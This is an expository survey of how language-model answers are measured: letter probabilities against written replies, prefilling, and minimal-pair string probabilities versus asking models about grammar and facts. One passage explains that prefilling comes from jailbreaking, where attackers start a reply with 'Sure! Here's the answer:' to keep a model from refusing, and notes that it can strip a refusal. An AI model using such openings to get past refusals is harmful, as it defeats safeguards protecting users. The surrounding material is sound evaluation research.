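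The better result depends on what the tester wants to know. A person who declines to comment may still have a view, and the letter probabilities might reveal something similar in a model that refuses to answer. But a refusal isn't a false statement, so an honesty test that counts every mismatch as a lie would be wrong about these 895 questions.

Refusals don't explain all of the disagreement. With the dummy example ending in "Answer: C", letter scoring picked C about 85% of the time for the 70B Llama 2, compared with 32.1% when the instruction was to start with a letter. The classified replies were spread more evenly over the options. The example's letter apparently carried over into the first-token probabilities much more than into the written answers. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the letter scores and the written answers shifted toward A and B, so the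 format affects written answers too.

Adding worked examples to a prompt can reduce agreement on factual questions too. When Lyu and colleagues added one to five examples to Belebele prompts, agreement between the probability readouts and the generated answers fell for all four models they tested. Benchmarks often include such examples to help a model answer in the right format, so a prompt that concentrates probability on the answer letters may not be the one that best predicts what the model tells a user.

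### Which readout is steadier

When two readouts disagree, we can compare them by changing the question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and seeing which readout changes less. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, did this on MMLU with four models. They introduced typos, swapped letters within words, swapped words, reordered the options and added new options. For the three changes to the wording, they ran every version of a question with five option orders and took the majority answer, so that a preference for one option letter wouldn't look like sensitivity to typos.

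They measured consistency with entropy, which is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if its answers split evenly between two options.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Typos: first token | Typos: written | Reordering: first token | Reordering: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
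| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were clearly steadier than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates. For Mistral, which usually starts its answer with the letter it was asked for, the two were about equally steady. Accuracy followed the same pattern. Gemma scored 50.8% on its written answers and 30.2% on its first tokens, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

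Adding the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" changed the Llama and Gemma models' first-token choices on up to nearly 70% of questions. Their written answers changed much less often. For Mistral, the first-token choice and the written answer each changed on about a quarter of the questions.

The preference for particular letters, discussed in the previous section, is also partly a first-token effect. For Gemma and the 7B Llama 2, the written answers showed less of this bias than the first-token answers, even after PriDe was used to correct the first-token answers. A researcher who corrects the letter probabilities of such a model is adjusting a distribution that has little to do with the model's written answers.

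Refusals complicate the comparison, because a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. For this reason, the 7B Llama 2 had no measurable letter bias in its written answers to the moral-scenario questions. Some of the Llama models' consistency may therefore come from repeated refusals. But Gemma rarely answered outside the listed options, and its written answers were still much more consistent than its first tokens.

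*Look at the Text* also tried reading later tokens: the second for Llama 2, which always opened with a space, and the third for Gemma, which usually repeated the word "Answer:" before its letter. This made the results slightly more robust, though not as robust as the written answers. For Gemma at least, much of the mismatch apparently arose because the answer letter came after the first token.

*My Answer is C* had also found written answers steadier than first tokens on opinion questions, with one exception. Over ten option orders and with the loosest instruction, entropy for the 7B Llama 2 was 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for written answers. The exception was Mixtral, with 0.52 for first tokens and 0.68 for written answers.

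### What small letter probabilities can show

Researchers still use letter scoring on models that don't begin their replies with a letter. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that the relative letter probabilities are meaningful for any reasonably competent model, even if its most likely reply starts with filler such as "The answer is". The paper combines the scores of equivalent tokens, such as "a" and "A", before choosing the top answer, and reports many cases where this changes the choice.

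Measurements by Cappelletti and colleagues partly support this view. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was usually not an option letter, but the correct letter was usually the most probable of the four. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an option letter was the most probable first token on only 2.4% of questions, but choosing the most probable of the four letters gave the right answer on 97.1%. On MMLU, the corresponding figures were 9.5% and 63.1%.

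Gemma-2-9B is a counterexample. It scored 31.8% on SciQ under letter scoring, but 98.3% when the researchers supplied the first words of its reply. The model could identify the correct answers, but its letter probabilities barely reflected this without those words.

Guo and colleagues found the same contrast within one family of models, Qwen3. In the forecasting task described earlier, they rescaled the tiny probabilities of the permitted numbers, and the resulting forecasts separated correct from incorrect readers no better than chance (AUROC 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). They also rescaled the probabilities of "True" and "False" to test whether the models recognized their own correct answers to trivia questions. The two words together had a median probability of at most five in a hundred million, but the AUROC was 0.86. A low total probability is therefore a warning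 sign, but it doesn't prove that the rescaled score is useless. To find out, the tester has to compare the score with something else, such as the written answers.

### Supplying the opening words

If the model opens with something other than a letter, the tester can write the opening for it, which is called prefilling. The tester starts the model's reply with words such as "My answer is", and the model continues as if it had written them. The tester then reads the letter probabilities at the next position, P(a | x, supplied words). In the worked example, supplying "Sure" gives A 0.8, B 0.1 and C 0.1, so the highest-scoring letter now matches the answer in the full reply.

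Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from jailbreaking, where attackers supply a phrase such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" to keep a model from refusing. They tested it on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 benchmarks, using the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy rose for every model, with gains ranging from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The letter probabilities also matched accuracy more closely on most measures.

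Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options was less reliable than prefilling the opening of the model's answer. The instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% from prefilling. But on the easier half of the ARC science test, the same instruction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%.

Supplying the start of a model's answer, or prefilling, doesn't always get the model to produce a letter. On MMLU, prefilling raised the share of questions on which the top token was a letter from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4. For Mistral-Nemo on a test of social reasoning, the share fell slightly. Prefilling also lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on a set of moral stories from 77.5% to 64.3%. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the study of number choices, Mistral-7B-Instruct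 gave valid whole numbers a total probability below one in ten thousand after prefilling. Testers who use prefilling need to check the total probability of valid answers again afterwards.

A simple check is to sum the probabilities of the options' first tokens. Guo and colleagues treat a median sum below one half as a failure. In their forecasting task, they supplied the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" to lead into the answer, which raised the median from below one half to above it on all nine models they scored. With the same options and rescaling, the average AUROC for three Qwen3 models rose from 0.49 to 0.62. That is still weak, but the probabilities were now measured where the models were about to give a forecast.

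Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled letters with freely written answers and found that the letters were similarly accurate, and sometimes more accurate. This supports using prefilling in benchmarks, but it doesn't show that prefilling recovers the answer the model would have written. As the Mistral results above show, two readouts can have almost the same accuracy and still differ on many questions.

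Prefilling can also remove a refusal. If the 7B Llama 2 refuses a moral question, a tester who starts its reply with "My answer is" may find that the model then assigns a high probability to one answer letter, which it would never have given in ordinary use. That letter could still be evidence of what the model believes, and perhaps better evidence than the refusal, but it can't be treated as the model's statement.

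### Opening tokens in recent models

Recent models can be extremely consistent in how they begin a reply. On mathematics problems, the tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that the model solved 96.66% of the problems when forced to begin with that token, and 96.63% when forced to begin with the twentieth most likely.

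In the formula above, P(t | x) was close to 1 for one opening and close to 0 for the others, but the model was almost equally likely to reach the right answer after each of them. If the chance of an answer doesn't depend on the opening at all, supplying a different opening can't change it.

This independence doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3.6-27B gave its most probable opening a probability of 0.974, and its accuracy fell from 96.39% after that opening to 90.13% after the twentieth most probable. The accuracy of the untuned version of Gemma4-31B fell from 70.01% to 55.30%. The openings were also mostly words like "First" and "Let", which start an explanation. The independence doesn't extend to option letters, because forcing a reply to a multiple-choice question to begin with "B" normally decides the answer.

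Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem before answering. This trace is part of the model's input when it produces the answer letter. If the trace concludes that A is correct, the model will usually give "A" a probability near 1, which shows mainly that it follows its own conclusion.

Suppose seven traces out of ten conclude A and three conclude C, and each time the model gives the letter it reached 0.99. A tester who reads one run will see near-certainty for A or near-certainty for C. Averaging the letter probabilities over the ten runs gives A about 0.70, which is a much better estimate of how likely the model is to answer A. In general,

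P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(a | x, z), summed over every possible trace z

There are too many possible traces to list, so the tester has to sample some and average the results. Letter scoring then loses its main advantage, that it needs only one run and no generated text. Measures of certainty within a trace also depend on where in the trace they are taken. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) studies this by scoring different segments and positions of the same responses from Qwen3, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4.

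### Evidence from models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. Such a repeat would compare first-token letters with classified full replies, on both factual and opinion questions, under several instructions. The 50% and 60% rates therefore describe older, small models, mostly from the Llama 2 family. They shouldn't be applied to current systems, but no one has shown that the problem has gone away.

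A few recent studies made narrower comparisons, and several found close agreement. In their forecasting work, Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer reading-comprehension questions from 240 passages. Whenever their program could identify the greedy written answer, it matched the most probable letter. This agreement depended on a simple prompt that asked plainly for one of four letters. When the prompt included a second instruction, the same models put nearly all their probability on tokens outside the scored set.

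*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gets answers from Qwen3.6-27B through both token probabilities and written replies, with the model's reasoning switched off. To get the probabilities, the researchers supply the start of a structured reply, up to the answer field, and score each option as the continuation. In a test about derailment, the two methods gave the same answer for every conversation. However, the model chose the same one of the two options nearly every time, so the methods had little opportunity to disagree.

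*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) has the broadest recent comparison of the two. It asks models to rate generic statements such as "Ducks lay eggs". Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating on 95% to 99% of items, depending on the question. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so on as few as 58%. Nearly all the probability was on valid ratings for every model, so openings like "Sure" can't explain the difference.

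The paper suggests technical causes for the disagreement. A model writes a number one token at a time, and the most probable first token may not begin the most probable number. If 70, 75 and 78 each have a probability of 0.15 and 80 has 0.30, then 80 is the most probable rating, but a model that writes digits separately will start with 7, because the probabilities of the three numbers that begin with 7 add up to 0.45. The two kinds of run also divided the prompt into tokens slightly differently for some models. The paper therefore treats the measured disagreement as an upper bound on how far a model's written ratings depart from what its probabilities encode.

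## Scoring sentences against asking the model about them

Direct measurement compares the probabilities a model assigns to rival sentences, without asking it anything. Most research comparing this method with questioning concerns grammar, because linguists have large collections of sentences that English speakers accept or reject, and researchers can check the results of both methods against them.

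### One pair of sentences, two procedures

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as the form of a verb:

- Every child has studied.
- Every child have studied.

The shared words "Every child" cancel, as in the earlier example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "has" a probability of 0.08 and "have" 0.002, and gives "studied" a probability of 0.001 after "has" and 0.002 after "have". The sentence with "has" is 40 times as probable at the verb but half as probable at the last word, so it is 20 times as probable overall.

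The two sentences in a pair have to be closely matched because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. BLiMP, a widely used collection, contains 67,000 English pairs in 67 sets of 1,000, with each set isolating one phenomenon, according to *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations*. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

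A metalinguistic prompt is a question to the model about the same sentences. Hu and Levy used two kinds. In one, they showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it was a good sentence of English, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as a reply. In the other, they numbered both sentences and asked which was better, 1 or 2.

### Hu and Levy's four experiments

Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three wordings of the question on four tasks.

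| Task | Material | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ..." |
| Choose between two last words | 395 pairs | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 minimal pairs | "Every child has studied" |
| Choose between two sentences | The same 735 pairs | "Every child has studied" or "have studied" |

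The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not among them, because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models.

Direct measurement did at least as well as the prompts, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when the prompt addressed it as a writing assistant. The most indirect question worked relatively well for the largest Flan-T5 on the same task, and for the two davinci models when they chose between two last words.

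The third task's scoring favoured direct measurement, which only had to rank the two sentences in a pair. The prompted model had to favour "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the bad one, so a model that always favours "Yes" scores 50%, even if it always gives "Yes" a higher probability for the good sentence. The fourth task removed this difference by showing the model both sentences. Prompted accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance, while the direct scores stayed the same by definition.

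Hu and Levy also measured how closely the two methods agreed from item to item. The correlation weakened as the task moved away from predicting a word, and as the wording put more text between the quoted sentence and the answer. The simplest wording for the first task puts the question before the unfinished butterfly sentence, so a model could ignore the question and just continue the sentence. The most roundabout wording puts the unfinished sentence first, followed by a question about the best next word and then "Answer:", so the model has to use the question to know what to write.

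The study measured prompted answers as token probabilities too. For a yes-or-no question, for example, the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after the prompt. Probabilities measured on a bare sentence usually did better than probabilities measured after a question. The title's claim that prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements is therefore not about generated text, and the experiments don't show that probabilities do better than written answers.

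For the Flan-T5 models, even the direct score for a whole sentence was an approximation. These models learn to fill gaps in text, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

### The dispute over 80 sentences

A dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) did involve written answers. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. The sentences, half of which were correct, covered eight phenomena, including adjective order and centre embedding, which places one clause inside another. Each model answered each question ten times, for 2,400 replies in all.

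The models were right 57.2% of the time. They said that a sentence was correct in 74.7% of replies, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When asked the same question ten times, a model contradicted its more frequent answer 1.84 times on average. Taking only the more frequent answer for each sentence raised the share of "yes" answers to 85.0%. Eighty native English speakers who judged the same sentences were more consistent and much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones.

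Dentella and colleagues take the changing answers as evidence that the models weren't applying any consistent rule. This inference is weak because the models ran on default settings, which allowed repeated replies to vary. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8, sampling will produce about two "No" replies in ten, whatever the model has learned about grammar. Sampling less easily explains the bias toward "yes".

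Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They turned the materials into minimal pairs by writing a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the feature under test, then compared the probabilities of the two strings. By this measure, the davinci models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where the human participants were also below chance, at 47.1%. The more probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of magnitude 0.74 for text-davinci-002 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003.

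They also questioned the answer key. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had labelled ungrammatical. A model that disagrees with the key on such a sentence may be following ordinary usage.

In *Reply to Hu et al.* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original researchers objected that the new test compared two sentences instead of judging one. They argued that if string probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found in the new data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003.

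| Readout | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer about one sentence | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| String probability of one sentence, with the best cut-off | 60% | 58% |
| String probabilities of a minimal pair | At or near 100%, except on centre embedding | At or near 100%, except on centre embedding |

The last two rows use the same kind of probability and differ only in whether each sentence has a matched partner. A long grammatical sentence with rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one, so a single cut-off was unlikely to work. The high scores on minimal pairs are still good evidence that the models had learned the distinctions, since length and vocabulary can't explain why one of two matched sentences gets a higher probability. But Leivada and colleagues are right that the human participants weren't comparing matched sentences, and without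 further correction, string probability doesn't show whether a model accepts either sentence in a pair.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the questions with the prompt given to the human participants, which told them to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias toward "yes" disappeared for text-davinci-003 but not for text-davinci-002, and both models stayed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants on the original answer key. Leivada and colleagues dispute how the replies were coded, citing one that read "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" and was counted as correct. They don't say how many such cases there were, so it's unclear how much the scores would change. If the newer models' results hold, much of the original failure was specific to older models.

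### Task demands in smaller models

Developmental psychologists face a similar problem when they test children. Babies of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, before they can say the word themselves. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call this kind of requirement a task demand, a part of a task that is difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, turning a sum into a word problem adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

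Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. To answer a metalinguistic prompt, a model has to know the grammar, but it also has to interpret the question and connect it to the quoted sentence. Hu and Frank expected these extra demands to hurt weak models more than strong ones, just as they hurt younger children more than older ones. The alternative was that a weak model would do equally badly however they tested it.

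"Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models" compares measuring probabilities directly with metalinguistic prompts, which ask the model about the language. It tests both methods on word prediction and grammar, using BLiMP and the minimal pairs from the PNAS dispute for grammar. As expected, the prompts gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. So a small model's failure to answer a question about grammar is poor evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar.

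Hu and Frank's second comparison did involve generated text. In one of their reasoning problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the correct price is $1.50. In the forced-choice version, they compared the average log probability per token of the correct and intuitive answers. In the production version, the model wrote its own answer, which they labelled by hand. Models scored lower in the production version, and the gap was again larger for less capable models.

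This is closer to comparing probabilities with written answers, but the two versions aren't equally hard. A model passes the forced-choice version if "$1.50" scores higher than "$3", even if it would write "$5". Hu and Frank acknowledge that the choice of options matters, and cite other work in which generated answers did better than forced choice. That work deliberately included wrong options that were hard to reject.

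### Prompting overtakes string probability in larger models

The gap reversed in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025). Task demands alone can't explain this, because the gap would then shrink as models improved and eventually close. The study tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*.

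The researchers computed two preferences for each pair. If S₁ and S₂ are the two sentences, the direct preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The prompted preference comes from asking the question twice. Prompt p₁ lists S₁ first and prompt p₂ lists it second, so "1" means S₁ in the first prompt and "2" means S₁ in the second:

ΔMeta = ½ × [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

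A positive value favours S₁ in both formulas. In the invented example, "Every child has studied" is 20 times as probable as its counterpart, so ΔDirect is log 20, or 3.0. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.70 and "2" 0.25 when that sentence comes first, and "1" 0.55 and "2" 0.40 when it comes second. The model prefers "1" both times, so its choice of sentence changes with the order, but the preference is stronger when "1" is the grammatical sentence. The two log ratios, 1.03 and −0.32, average to a ΔMeta of 0.36, a much weaker preference for the grammatical sentence than ΔDirect shows.

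Song and colleagues used eight wordings of the question and added "My answer is" before reading the probabilities, to avoid the first-token mismatch described earlier. They therefore measured both the sentence scores and the model's answers as probabilities, as Hu and Levy did.

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate under direct measurement, and models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted. Direct accuracy was similar across sizes, so the reversal came mainly from larger models answering the questions better.

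Both methods were accurate, but they didn't agree much beyond what their accuracy would produce. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25 across models and prompts. Methods with a kappa of 0.25 can still agree on far more than a quarter of the pairs. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of pairs. With the same accuracy and a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on 86.5%, but when one was wrong, the other would also be wrong only about a third of the time. As with first tokens and written answers, two methods can be similarly accurate and still often disagree.

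### Whether a model reports its own probabilities

A model may answer prompts correctly because it somehow accesses its own string probabilities and reports them. Song and colleagues call this introspection and designed a test for it. If a model introspects, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than another model's.

The choice of the other model matters because two models with different training data will disagree about many sentences, so A could predict itself better than it predicts B without any introspection. The fairest comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained on the same data in a different order. OLMo 2's developers had released several such copies of its 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions.

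Song and colleagues ran the test on the 294 pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed. Among the OLMo models, a model's prompted preferences had an average correlation of 0.14 with the direct preferences of other OLMo models and 0.13 with its own. On the full set of pairs, both correlations were 0.36. One of the eight questions asked which sentence the model itself, as a large language model, was more likely to produce.

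They repeated the test on a simpler task, choosing which of two words should continue a text. Some of the texts were random strings of words with no right continuation. Introspection should be easier to detect on these texts, because two methods can't agree on them just by both being correct. The OLMo models' average correlations were 0.18 with other OLMo models and 0.19 with themselves, which isn't a significant difference.

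The near-twins are a strict control, but their direct preferences were so similar that even a model with some access to its own probabilities would predict its twin almost as well as itself. Comparisons with less similar models make such access easier to detect. After allowing for how similar each pair of models was, Song and colleagues found that self-prediction was, if anything, slightly worse than expected.

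Earlier work by Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, but it first trained the models to make such predictions and didn't control for similarity in this way. Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a null result and that larger or closed models might behave differently. For the models they tested, a tester has no good reason to treat an answer about a sentence as the model's report of that sentence's probability, so a conflict between the two doesn't necessarily mean the model has misreported anything.

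### Text that models rarely produce

Pasternak found that prompting had a much larger advantage in judging whether the stress in a sentence fits the context. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Both sentences are grammatical, so the model has to use the question to choose between them.

Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stressed word in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. For direct measurement, he compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences as its own reply. For the forced-choice prompt, he showed the model the context and both sentences and asked which was better. In a third method, he showed the model one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable.

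String probability beat chance for all 17 models and did better than prompting in the smaller ones, as in earlier studies. But forced choice did much better than string probability in the larger Gemma 4 models. The 31-billion-parameter version reached 95.3% with one wording and 91.7% with another. Qwen3.5 27B reached 91.3%, also significantly above its string-probability score. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contain some clues that don't depend on context, but these were too weak to account for the main results.

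Pasternak suggests that string probability suffers because the models rarely add stress marks unless asked. Both sentences in a pair contain a mark, so its low probability partly cancels out. But direct measurement then compares two very small probabilities, and something unrelated to meaning could determine which is larger. A forced-choice prompt already contains the marks, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write them.

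To test this, he replaced the usual marks with ten random ones that the models were even less likely to produce, such as "@%;" before the stressed word and ";%@" after it. If the explanation was right, string probability should lose more accuracy than forced choice. It did, even after he controlled for string probability's often higher starting score. Forced choice now significantly beat string probability in twelve cases, up from five, counting each combination of model and wording separately. String probability still beat chance for every model, so the models had learned something about stress that wasn't tied to familiar formatting.

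The test supports the prediction but doesn't isolate the cause. The one-sentence question also puts the marks in the input, yet accuracy on it fell to around chance with the random marks. Pasternak thinks having both sentences in the input may help more than having the marks there, but he acknowledges that his one-sentence prompts may have been poor. All the results also come from one feature of language.

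### The same words under two prompts

Direct measurement still depends on context, even when the researcher asks no question about the sentence. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how much the probabilities of a fixed text change when the prompt presents it differently. They had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write poems of up to 100 tokens about 1,089 animals or pairs of animals, using requests such as "Please write a poem about a hedgehog". They recorded the probability of each token, then fed the same tokens back after other prompts.

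Some of those prompts also asked for a poem in different words. Others presented the poem as an existing text and asked the model to rate it or give an opinion. The researchers never collected the ratings, because they only wanted to know how the request changed the poem's probabilities.

The measure was the average absolute difference in token probability between two prompts. If a token had a probability of 0.40 after the original request and 0.36 after another prompt, the difference was 0.04. The average was between 0.010 and 0.024 when both prompts were requests to write, and between 0.028 and 0.040 when one was a request to write and the other a request to evaluate. In each of the five models tested, three of which were instruction-tuned, the second average was 1.5 to 2.1 times the first. The differences were largest at the start of the poem and shrank as the model had more of the poem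 as context.

Marklová and colleagues interpret this as a functional counterpart to the human distinction between producing and perceiving language. Another, simpler explanation is that a good predictor of text should expect somewhat different words in the two cases, because a poem submitted for a rating could come from anyone, while a poem written on request comes from the model. The effect was also small. For Llama, the token probabilities after the two kinds of prompt correlated at about 0.97 to 0.98, compared with about 0.99 between two requests to write. The researchers say it's unclear how meaningful a difference of this size is, and they tested only simple poems and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

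The experiment shows that a sentence's string probability depends on how the sentence is presented. A tester who scores "Every child has studied" has to choose whether to present it alone, as the model's reply or as text from a user, and should keep that choice fixed throughout a test. The experiment doesn't test whether a model understands a poem or can judge it, since both measurements are string probabilities.

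### Two interpretations of the conflict

Hu and Levy propose that string probabilities show a model's competence and its replies to prompts show its performance. They were responding in part to the linguist Roni Katzir, who had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He reasoned that a person given more time can notice and correct a grammatical slip, but more time doesn't change the probabilities a model computes for a given text. Hu and Levy answer that a model's string probabilities can contain information that the model fails to use when answering a question, so a wrong answer to a question about grammar is, on their view, like a slip in speech.

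This account explains why small models can choose correctly between matched sentences but can't answer questions about them, and why the difference shrinks as models get larger. It fits the larger models less well. If prompted answers were an imperfect report of what the string probabilities contain, they could match direct measurement but shouldn't consistently beat it. They did consistently beat it for Song and colleagues' largest models and for Gemma 4.

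One could reply that style and word frequency also distort string probability, and that both methods measure the same underlying knowledge with different errors. Pasternak's results with random marks are compatible with this. But if the reply is right, string probability is another kind of performance with its own demands, rather than the competence that the prompts only approximate.

Pasternak suggests instead that a language model may use different knowledge to interpret the text it receives and to generate text in response. String probability would then test something like production, and prompting something like comprehension, and neither would be the true measure of what the model knows about language. He also describes a less favourable view of prompting, in which the model's answers about grammar are just facts it has learned, like a recipe, and are separate from its ability to use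 the language.

The production and comprehension account allows either method to be more accurate, and it doesn't require a model's answers to follow its own string probabilities. It therefore fits the recent evidence better, but partly because it predicts less. It doesn't predict which method should be more accurate on a given sentence. Choosing between two sentences and judging one both require comprehension, so task demands are still needed to explain why the same model did much better at choosing.

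The failure to find introspection doesn't settle the matter either. We would expect that failure if models used separate knowledge for production and comprehension, but also if both methods drew on the same knowledge of English, shared by nearly identical models, and each method made its own errors.

With a small model, comparing the probabilities of matched sentences is a better test of grammar than asking the model about them. With a large one, a tester should use both methods and report where the results differ, without assuming that the probabilities show what the model really knows. Accuracy can guide the choice of method for testing grammar but not for testing belief, as explained earlier.

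Pasternak suggests that researchers next test kinds of text that models may tend not to produce, such as plainly false statements, nonstandard dialects and socially unacceptable language. If training makes a model unlikely to write false sentences, as it does with unrequested bold type, the string probabilities of those sentences could poorly predict which of them the model would accept when asked. His study doesn't test this.

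## How the readouts compare on questions of fact

"If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck" is grammatical but false. A model trained on human writing should still give it a fairly high probability, because people often repeat the superstition. Comparing string probabilities usually identifies the grammatical sentence in a matched pair, but on questions of fact it may only measure how often people say something.

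### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely under the text a model learned from. They distinguish these falsehoods from errors a model makes because it has learned too little. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152643 when asked for 1241 × 123, because it hadn't learned to multiply reliably. Larger models should make fewer errors like this but produce more imitative falsehoods, because they match their training text more closely.

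To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They tried the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 more without testing them on the model. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer.

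The benchmark has two versions. In the written version, the model answers in a full sentence with greedy decoding, and the researchers judge whether the answer is true. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false. In the probability version, the model sees the question but not the possible answers. The researchers compute the string probability of each true and false reference answer, and take the share that belongs to the true ones:

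score = Σ P(a | x) over the true answers ÷ Σ P(a | x) over all the reference answers

Suppose the two true answers have probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001, and the two false ones 0.0006 and 0.0001. The score is 0.0003 ÷ 0.0010, or 0.30. (These numbers are invented.)

The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true written answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so most of its true answers were uninformative. In the version scored by token probabilities, no model did significantly better than random guessing.

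Larger models generally did worse in both versions. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful in its written answers than one about a sixtieth of its size. In the probability version, the model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million. The trend also appeared in families other than GPT-3, whose largest model could have looked worse than the smaller GPT-3 models because the questions were filtered against it. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but didn't involve misconceptions.

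Agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the models believed the superstitions. A greedy answer and a string score both depend on which text is likely to follow the same prompt, so an imitative falsehood will usually affect both.

Larger models no longer did worse on TruthfulQA when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, listed the answers with letters and compared the letters' probabilities. These were different models, so the format may not explain the whole change. But a model might give a superstition a high probability as a continuation and still favour the true answer when the prompt lists both. The 70B Llama 2 that Lyu and colleagues tested did much better on TruthfulQA in its written answers than under letter scoring, so letter scoring isn't the better readout in general.

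### Completions and answers about chance

Dice and coins make a simpler test because the right probabilities aren't in dispute. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared two readouts in more than 500 such settings, using open models from the Llama 3, Yi, Gemma, Qwen2 and Mistral families.

The study measures the model's "Revealed Belief" by giving it an unfinished story, such as one about a fair six-sided die that ends "The die lands on face", and recording the probability of each number as the next token. It measures the "Stated Answer" with a multiple-choice question, such as how likely the die is to land on 2, with 1/4 and 1/6 among the options. This answer is also read from the option probabilities, so the study compares continuing a story with answering a question, and doesn't test generated text.

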